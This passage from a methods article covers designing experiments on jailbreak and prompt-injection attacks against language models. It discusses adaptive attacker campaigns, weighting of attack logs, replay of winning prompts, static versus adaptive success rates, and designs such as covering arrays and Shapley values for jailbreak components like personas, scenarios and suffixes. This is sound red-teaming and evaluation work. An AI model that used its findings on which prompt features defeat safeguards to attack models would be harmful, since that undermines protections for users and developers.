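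Campaigns that share a memory aren't separate units either. ACEA can store what worked in past battles and pass it to the attacker in the next one. If a tester ran 50 campaigns without a persona and then 50 with one, the later campaigns would benefit from what the attacker had learned in the earlier ones. Shen and colleagues therefore reset the attacker's memory before each combination of defence and target. Even so, they report that the attacker started in a different state for one target than for the other three, so comparisons with that target also reflect differences in the attacker. If the tester can't reset the memory, all the campaigns that share it count as one unit. The same applies to campaigns run by an attacker that trains on its results.

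### Randomising features during a campaign

To learn whether adding B to the next prompt helps, the tester can let the attacker favour B in some situations as long as chance makes the final choice. Suppose a program uses B in 20% of first attempts and 80% of second attempts. For the same 1,000 requests, the expected results are:

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 110 of 200 | 360 of 800 |
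| Second attempts | 135.2 of 424 | 23.2 of 106 |
| Pooled success rate | 39.3% | 42.3% |
| Reweighted success rate | 47.0% | 37.0% |

The pooled rates again make B look harmful. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each success by the probability of the choice that the program made. With *T* attempts in total, the estimated success rate with B is

(1/*T*) Σ *y*ₜ/*e*ₜ,

where the sum covers the attempts with B, *y*ₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *e*ₜ is the probability of using B in attempt *t*. Here that is (110/0.2 + 135.2/0.8)/1,530 = 47.0%. The same calculation without B gives 37.0%, and the difference is the true effect of 10 points.

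The reweighted effect is an average over the attempts the attacker made. Of the 1,530 attempts, 940 were on hard requests, which make up half of the benchmark. If B had helped more on easy requests than on hard ones, the reweighted effect would have been smaller than the average effect over the benchmark.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier. The 624 attempts with B are about as informative as 413 equally weighted ones, and if the program had used B only 1% of the time at some stage, each attempt with B from that stage would have counted 100 times. Hadad and colleagues show that weighted estimates from adaptive experiments can also have heavy tails, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Their remedy uses a prediction of each outcome to reduce the noise, then gives less weight to periods in which an option was unlikely to be chosen. With suitable weights, the usual normal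 intervals become valid in large samples. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides similar intervals for experiments in which the choice also depends on context, such as the type of request.

These methods have two requirements that an ordinary attack log doesn't meet:

1. The probabilities must be known. A language model that decides to add a persona doesn't report the probability with which it did so, and asking it for one afterwards wouldn't produce a reliable answer. A separate program should draw the feature and record the probability, and the attacker should then write a prompt that contains it.
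2. Every option must have some chance of being chosen at every stage. In the original example, the attacker never used B first and always used it second, so no weights could correct the results.

CART comes fairly close to meeting them. It chooses risk categories by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each category from a distribution based on that category's past results, then picks the category with the highest number. If one category has had four tests without a failure and another has had no tests, CART picks the untested one five times in six. A tester could reconstruct such probabilities from the test history. Zhang and colleagues instead report unweighted failure rates for each attack strategy, and caution that early successes steer the search towards similar strategies.

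Hadad and colleagues also assume that each trial involves a new, independent subject, but an attacker retries the same request. If the tester resets the attacker's memory between requests, the requests are independent of one another. Resampling whole requests, as in the roleplay experiment, then gives an interval that accounts for the dependence between attempts at the same request.

### Replaying finished prompts

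A tester can also let the attacker finish, collect the successful prompts, cut them into segments and test every combination of segments in a new factorial experiment. The tester again assigns the features, every request appears in every run, and no run depends on the answers from earlier ones. The complete prompts also need new trials, since they were selected because they had succeeded.

Replay can still exaggerate the importance of each part. Suppose that ordinary prompts with a persona, a scenario and a suffix succeed 40% of the time, and ordinary prompts with only the scenario and suffix succeed 30% of the time. An attacker writes 20 versions of the complete prompt, whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and keeps the best, which succeeds about 59% of the time on average. If the extra 19 points depend on how the three parts fit together, removing the persona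 lowers the rate to 30%, so the persona seems to add 29 points. But an attacker without a persona would have tuned the other two parts to each other and reached about 49%, so the persona adds about 10 points for an attacker who can adapt.

The same tuning produces misleading interactions, because a prompt with any part missing loses the benefit of the fit between the parts. A tester can check for this by having the attacker tune some prompts with the persona and some without it, then replaying both kinds with and without a persona. If the persona adds 29 points to prompts tuned with it but changes little when added to prompts tuned without it, the difference comes mostly from tuning.

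Replay is a good way to find out what a particular jailbreak, such as one circulating online, relies on. The results apply to other requests only if the tester keeps some requests out of the search. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Red-teamers developed attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured the attacks' success on the others.

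Results from replay can also be unfair to particular models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that some attacks tuned on one model don't work well on others, and that a model used to create the prompts may be at a disadvantage. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. To compare several models, it is therefore better to tune the prompts on a fairly robust model that isn't in the comparison.

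Similarly, an attacker that uses a judge's scores to choose prompts will also choose prompts that score well only because the judge makes errors. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final evaluation where possible.

### How far static tests understate adaptive success

Static tests can miss most of what an adaptive attacker could achieve. In CAISI's test of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, which red-teamers developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it.

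Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that rely on special prompting had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a standard benchmark, compared with more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For each defence, they used the attack they expected to work best and assumed a large computing budget, so their results show what a determined attacker could achieve rather than how often attacks succeed in practice.

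*AutoDojo* (2026) used few queries and only the information that a deployed agent reveals. It too achieved higher success rates than static attacks against many defences that had looked strong. The defences held up best when the user's request spelled out exactly what the agent should do, so how far a static test underestimates attack success depends on the task.

Most such comparisons change several things at once. The adaptive attacker often gets more attempts and may also be a better writer of prompts. Repetition alone can account for a large increase, as CAISI found when 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, separated repetition from adaptation. They hid instructions in the business data that an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to read, in 96 scenarios:

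| Attack | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.2% |
| The same text, three attempts | 68.8% |
| Up to three attempts, revised after each failure | 77.1% |

Repetition added 13.6 points and revision another 8.3. The 95% interval for the gain from revision runs from −4 to +21 points, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that revision helped. The gain was only about 4 points when the hidden text contained more explicit instructions. But three attempts give an attacker little opportunity to learn, and the attacks that CAISI and Nasr et al. developed over longer searches gained far more. Repetition can't explain CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, because the red-teamers had finished revising the attacks before they tried them on the new tasks.

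Nearly all this evidence concerns hidden instructions, not direct jailbreaks. An exception is the evidence on RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds optimised text to the prompt. Two of the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried against RPO succeeded 98% and 96% of the time.

### Screening first, then testing under adaptation

An adaptive campaign takes many calls to the model, so the tester can first screen the seven features with static prompts. For example, the 16-run resolution IV design with 100 requests takes 1,600 trials. The tester then runs adaptive campaigns in a full factorial experiment on the three most promising features. With 50 requests, eight runs and up to 20 attempts per campaign, this second stage takes 400 campaigns and at most 8,000 attempts. Testing all seven features with adaptive campaigns in the 16-run design would take up to 16,000 attempts and still leave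 two-factor interactions aliased.

If effects vary between requests as much as in the earlier examples, the 400 campaigns would give each main effect a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is small enough to detect a 13-point effect reliably, but a 5-point effect would probably go undetected.

Screening works poorly when the static prompts almost never succeed, because even the features most useful to an adaptive attacker then have effects close to zero. To avoid this, the tester can screen on a less protected version of the model or use a graded score. The tester should also include at least one low-ranked feature in the second stage as a check, because a feature that only works after careful tuning will look weak in the first stage whatever the success rate.

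A feature can also have a larger effect on static prompts than on campaigns. Suppose a persona raises the success rate of static prompts by 20 points but that of campaigns by only 3, because attackers who can't use a persona find something else that works. Blocking personas would then stop many people who copy prompts from the internet but do little against an attacker who keeps trying.

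## Choosing between an orthogonal array and other methods

The 16-run array in the two-stage plan above is one of many ways to study seven features. The best choice depends on what the tester wants to know and how much work each new combination takes. Some methods estimate the features' effects, while others only search for a combination that breaks the model or for the strongest prompt.

### Testing every combination or drawing them at random

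With up to about five features, a full factorial needs at most 32 combinations and no assumptions about which interactions are small. With more features, a tester who writes prompts by hand will usually prefer an orthogonal array. If a program can assemble the prompts, another option is to flip a coin for each feature in every trial.

Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) studied this approach in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*. They took the idea from laboratory experiments in which each cell receives a random set of genetic changes. The experimenter chooses only the probability of including each treatment. Their main result is that including each treatment with probability ½ is close to optimal, whatever the highest order of interaction in the model. With this choice, the expected squared error of the estimated effects is within a factor of 1 + O(ln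 *n* / *n*) of the minimum, where *n* is the number of trials.

Probabilities of ½ work because, on average, they leave no effect mixed with any other. When each effect is written as a column of +1s and −1s, as before, the average product of two columns is the product of (2*d*ᵢ − 1) over the features that belong to only one of the two effects. This is zero when every probability is ½. If every feature had a probability of 0.3, the persona's column and the persona–scenario column would have an average product of −0.4.

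In any one random draw, the columns are slightly correlated. With 800 trials, the typical correlation is 1/√800, or 0.035. A three-factor interaction of −9.4 points, like the one in the roleplay experiment, would shift the estimate for a feature that has no effect by about 0.3 points. In the eight-run array for seven features, the same interaction could shift that estimate by the full 9.4 points.

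Random draws are slightly less precise than an orthogonal array. Shyamal and colleagues compared 64 random draws with a 64-run resolution V fraction for eight treatments that did not interact. The average squared error was 0.16 for the random draws and 0.14 for the fraction. Random draws are a bad idea with only a few prompts. If a tester draws eight prompts at random for seven features, there is a 20% chance that some feature never varies or that two features can't be told apart.

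The theory assumes independent trials and normally distributed noise, and its guarantee is too conservative to use for planning. The number of trials it requires grows like *kp*³ᵏ ln *p*, where *p* is the number of features and *k* is the highest order of interaction. For seven features and two-factor interactions, that expression is about 458,000. In simulations, a probability of ½ also gave the smallest errors with ten treatments and only 200 trials. A jailbreak tester should still try each request with several random combinations, so that differences in difficulty between requests mostly cancel out.

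Shyamal and colleagues also describe a version with several rounds, which adjusts the probabilities to make up for combinations that earlier rounds happened to miss. The adjustment depends only on which combinations were sampled, not on whether they succeeded, so it avoids the biases of an adaptive attack log.

### Covering arrays

A developer who has just repaired a model may only want to know whether any combination of two or three features still breaks it. A covering array of strength *t* contains every combination of levels of any *t* factors at least once, and it takes fewer runs than an orthogonal array, which must contain each combination equally often. *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), from the manual for the statistics program JMP, gives a six-run covering array for all pairs among seven on/off factors, where an orthogonal array needs eight runs. The saving grows with the strength.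 *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives a covering array that covers every combination of any three out of ten on/off factors in 13 tests, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024.

Software testers use these arrays because most faults involve only a few settings. Kuhn and colleagues discuss a web server in which a single setting caused roughly 40% of the failures, and three or fewer settings accounted for almost 90%. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule, and cites studies in which testing all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. We don't know whether jailbreaks follow the rule, though in the roleplay experiment, prompts with any two of the three parts succeeded at least half the time.

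JMP lists the usual conditions for using covering arrays. One is that a test typically gives the same result every time, so repeating it is wasteful. Language models don't meet this condition. If a combination succeeds in 30% of trials, a single trial misses it 70% of the time, and the tester needs nine trials for a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. Trying each prompt on many requests mostly solves this problem.

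A covering array also provides little evidence about causes. A prompt with seven factors contains 21 pairs of levels, and if it succeeds, the cause could be any of those pairs, a single feature or a larger combination. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a model's behaviour under combined changes to its input, notes that covering arrays aim at coverage and don't model how interactions affect behaviour. Covering arrays can also miss the strongest prompt. Four prompts are enough to cover all pairs of levels for the three roleplay parts, but if the tester picks the bare request, PS, PU and SU, the test omits the complete wrapper, which succeeded 80.2% of the time.

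The guarantee depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests that alter both an image and a question about it. Suppose a tester has six personas (three occupations, each in a short and a long version) and six scenarios (three settings, also short and long). If persona and scenario are two factors with six levels each, covering all pairs takes 36 prompts. If occupation, setting and the two lengths are four separate factors, nine prompts are enough, but they include at most nine of the 36 combinations of persona and scenario.

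### More features than runs

A supersaturated design, such as the six-run covering array for seven features, has too few runs to estimate the average and all the main effects. *Design of Experiments for Screening* explains that other main effects bias the estimate of at least one main effect in such a design, which has made these designs controversial. The evidence in their favour comes from cases where only a few factors matter and their effects are large.

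*The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) simulated supersaturated designs of three sizes. The chance of detecting real effects was lower for smaller effects and lowest in the most extreme design, which had 26 factors in 12 runs. Several of the analyses used the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. The version of the lasso that found the most real effects also produced the most false positives.

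If a second experiment follows, false positives make it larger. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026), which plans both stages together, notes that every additional factor kept after screening increases the number of runs in the next stage. A full factorial on four on/off features takes 16 runs, and one on seven takes 128.

Supersaturated designs rarely suit jailbreak tests. A 28-run Plackett–Burman design can test 26 features without mixing up their main effects, so the supersaturated design saves only 16 prompts. Testers rarely pick features at random, so many of the effects may be real. If each feature is present in half the runs, the average prompt contains 13 features and is unlikely to make sense.

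### Prompts that can hold only a few features

Chemists have the same difficulty when they test mixtures of compounds, because each well on a laboratory plate can hold only a limited number. *Large Row-Constrained Supersaturated Designs for High-throughput Screening* (Smucker, Wright and colleagues, 2024) develops supersaturated designs that stay within this limit. Xie and colleagues adapted the idea in *TCARD*, where every prompt has exactly *k* of *p* components.

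This rule always excludes arrays of strength 2, as it did in the earlier example with eight components. In such an array, each of the *p* features is present in half the runs and any two features are uncorrelated, so the number of features per prompt has a variance of *p*/4. If every prompt had the same number of features, the variance would be zero. For example, the eight-run array for seven features has seven prompts with three features and one with all seven, which gives a variance of 7/4.

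To measure how close a design comes to balance, Xie and colleagues set two targets. With *n* prompts, each component should appear in *r̄* = *nk*/*p* of them, and each pair should appear together in λ̄ = *nk*(*k* − 1)/(*p*(*p* − 1)). Their criterion adds up the departures from these targets:

Φ = (*w*₁/*p*) Σ(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)² + (*w*₂/C(*p*, 2)) Σ(λⱼₗ − λ̄)²,

where *r*ⱼ is the number of prompts with component *j*, λⱼₗ is the number with both *j* and *l*, C(*p*, 2) is the number of pairs, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each kind of balance. A program starts with a set of prompts and swaps components within a prompt as long as Φ falls.

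The test of Llama 3.1 8B used mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each prompt combined three of 15 components, which gives 455 possible combinations. Each design used 21 of these combinations on the same 200 problems. The targets were 4.2 prompts per component and 0.6 per pair, and with only 21 prompts, at least 42 of the 105 pairs never appeared together. The paper reports a replication imbalance of zero for its own designs, which can't be literally correct because no component can appear in 4.2 prompts.

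A pilot with 800 calls to the model helped set the weights, and the paper compares three designs with different tuned weights to six others. Results from all three tuned designs showed that accuracy fell with the instruction to define variables and set up equations, and with the instruction to organise the information in a table. Results from two of the three also suggested that the instructions to think step by step and to solve each part separately helped.

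The researchers then combined the three components that looked best in each design, did the same for the three that looked worst, and tried both prompts on new problems. The model solved about 83% without any components. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by between 4.2 and 7.1 points. The "best" prompts did little:

| Design | Change with the three best components | Standard error |
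|---|---|---|
| Tuned for five active components | +1.8 points | 1.6 |
| Tuned for four active components | +1.1 points | 1.3 |
| Random | +1.1 points | 1.3 |

The other six designs gained nothing or lost accuracy. None of the gains is clearly different from zero, and each method had only one set of 21 prompts, so the results don't show that balancing the design helped. Xie and colleagues do see a narrow advantage for their method, and they attribute the random design's success to chance. The paper recommends the design tuned for three active components when each prompt holds three. That design fitted the original data best, but it was the only one whose "worst" prompt didn't clearly lower accuracy.

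Another drawback of these designs is that they can't show whether the features help at all. Every prompt has three features, so adding one means removing another, and the data only show how features compare with each other. If all 15 features raised the success rate by 5 points each, every estimated effect would be zero. To measure whether they help, the tester also needs to test the bare request or prompts with different numbers of features.

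### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In the roleplay experiment, the persona's contribution depended on when it was added. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a part's contribution over all possible orders. Three parts have six orders. The persona comes first in two of them (+3.8 points), second in two (+31.2 after the scenario, +24.5 after the suffix) and last in two (+14.4), so its Shapley value is

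(2 × 3.8 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 2 × 14.4) / 6 = 15.35 points.

| Part | Shapley value | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 15.35 | 18.5 |
| Scenario | 23.60 | 26.7 |
| Suffix | 27.35 | 30.5 |
| Total | 66.30 | 75.7 |

The Shapley values add up to the complete wrapper's gain of 66.3 points, which the main effects don't. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists this property together with three others:

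- A part that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Two parts that always contribute equally get the same value.
- If the outcome is a sum of two others, the values add up in the same way.

Only Shapley values have all four properties.

With three parts, each Shapley value equals the main effect plus a third of the three-factor interaction, here 18.5 − 9.4/3 for the persona. The two-factor interactions don't enter at all. They could be large or zero, positive or negative, without changing any of the values. Three imaginary models show how much this can hide. Each always refuses the bare request and always complies with the complete prompt:

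| Parts needed for the model to comply | Shapley value of each part | Each two-factor interaction | Success rate after removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 33.3 | −25 | 100% |
| Any two | 33.3 | 0 | 100% |
| All three | 33.3 | +25 | 0% |

Blocking personas would completely stop this attack on the last model and do nothing on the other two, yet the Shapley values are identical.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies what information robot-control models rely on, therefore reports pairwise interactions separately. It averages the interaction between two parts over different sets of other parts. For the persona and the scenario, this average would be the 8.65 points calculated earlier, which still doesn't show that the interaction changes sign when the suffix is added.

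Exact Shapley values require testing every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated them for five instruction components of AI agents from all 32 combinations. It also found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases where a component helped more when others were already present. A tester who builds a prompt by adding the most helpful component at each step can therefore miss the best combination. After a full factorial, Shapley values require no further tests and give a convenient summary, but the tester should publish the success rates of all the combinations beside them.

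### Searching for the strongest prompt

Testers who only want the most successful prompt can use an evolutionary search or a bandit method. An evolutionary search tries a set of prompts, keeps the best, recombines and slightly alters them, and repeats. A bandit method gives more trials to the options that have done well so far.

In *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing*, Jiang, Legrand and colleagues (2018) compared orthogonal arrays with evolutionary search by simulating visitors to web pages whose elements affected the chance of a sale. For the Taguchi method, they tested every page in an orthogonal array, averaged the results for each setting and predicted that the best page would combine the settings with the best averages. They gave the evolutionary method the same number of visitors, spread over eight generations of pages.

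| Simulated problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Four elements with three settings each, no interactions | Evolution was better with few visitors; about equal above 500,000 |
| Eight elements, 15,552 combinations, no interactions | Evolution was better until about 5 million visitors |
| The same eight elements, with interactions between pairs | Evolution was better at every number of visitors |

When there were interactions, the page that the array predicted to be best was hardly better than the best page already in the array, as one would expect from aliasing. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to arrays, because Jiang and colleagues let the evolutionary algorithm learn from eight rounds and gave the array only one, with no follow-up runs. The algorithm also came from a commercial product, and one of the researchers worked for the company that made it.

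A search is a reasonable way to estimate how bad the worst-case jailbreak is. But it chooses prompts based on earlier results, so its log has all the problems of adaptive data. A tester who also wants to know why the winning prompt worked has to rerun it.

### Learning from prompts found in the wild

A tester could also label the features of existing jailbreak prompts and use regression to predict which prompts succeed. But these features tend to occur together, so even a large collection may contain few comparisons that isolate the effect of one feature.

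In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) labelled 78 prompts from a website by type and tried each prompt on 40 questions. The three types were pretending, which changes the context of the conversation, for example with a persona; attention shifting, which also changes the apparent task; and privilege escalation, which tries to lift the restrictions directly.

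| Type | Prompts | Also used pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 76 | – |
| Privilege escalation | 14 | 13 |
| Attention shifting | 5 | 4 |

Estimating the effect of pretending from these prompts means comparing 76 prompts that use it with two that don't. Any estimate of the effect of privilege escalation without pretending depends on a single prompt.

Narrower labels have the same problem. By the published counts, 70 prompts had a persona and 62 made the model assume some responsibility. Both are kinds of pretending, so at least 56 prompts had both. The two labels' success rates, 87.4% and 88.1%, are similar partly because the labels mostly cover the same prompts.

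Two kinds of privilege escalation had the highest success rates, 93.5% and 93.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that combining them with pretending made the prompts more complex and therefore stronger. That may be true, but the 93.5% comes from only two prompts, which may have been better written. A quarter of the questions were also on topics the model never refused, and excluding them widens the gap between the 93.5% group and the persona prompts from 6.1 to 8.1 percentage points.

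Selection adds another bias, because the collection contained only verified jailbreaks. If a prompt without a persona gets into such a collection only when something else makes it strong, the persona will look less useful than it is.

Features also overlap in work after 2023. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the annotated jailbreak conversations had several technique labels. The researchers examined techniques both alone and in combination, but the technique that most often appeared alone did so only 51 times.

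A model can predict jailbreak success well without identifying the text responsible. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 requests and trained classifiers to predict success from the target model's internal state after it processes the prompt. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for two others. On attack methods missing from the training data, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and accuracy on many of those methods was worse than guessing. The "features" in the title are patterns inside the target model, which a tester can't add to a prompt or remove from it. The lower accuracy on unseen methods also suggests that a regression on today's popular jailbreaks may not predict whether a new kind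 will succeed.

### Which method to use

| What the tester wants to know | Method | Combinations needed | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the effects of up to about five features | Full factorial | 32 for five features | None about interactions |
| The main effects of six or more features, with prompts written by hand | Orthogonal array | 16 or 32 for seven features | Interactions aliased with the main effects are small |
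| The same, with prompts that a program can assemble | Random combinations | A new draw for each trial | There are hundreds of trials |
| Whether any pair or triple of features breaks the model | Covering array | 6 for pairs of seven features; 13 for triples of ten | A combination that breaks the model does so reliably, whatever else is in the prompt |
| Which few of several dozen features matter | Supersaturated design | For example, 12 for 26 features | Few effects are real, and those are large |
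| Which features work best when a prompt can hold only a few | Design with a fixed number of features per prompt | For example, 21 for 15 features | Interactions are small; effects are only relative |
| How to divide the credit for one prompt's success | Shapley values | All of them: 8 for three parts | Interactions need a separate report |
| How successful the strongest prompt is | Evolutionary or bandit search | Depends on the search | The log doesn't explain the success |
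| Which features are worth testing | Prompts found in the wild | No new ones | An experiment has to confirm the effects |
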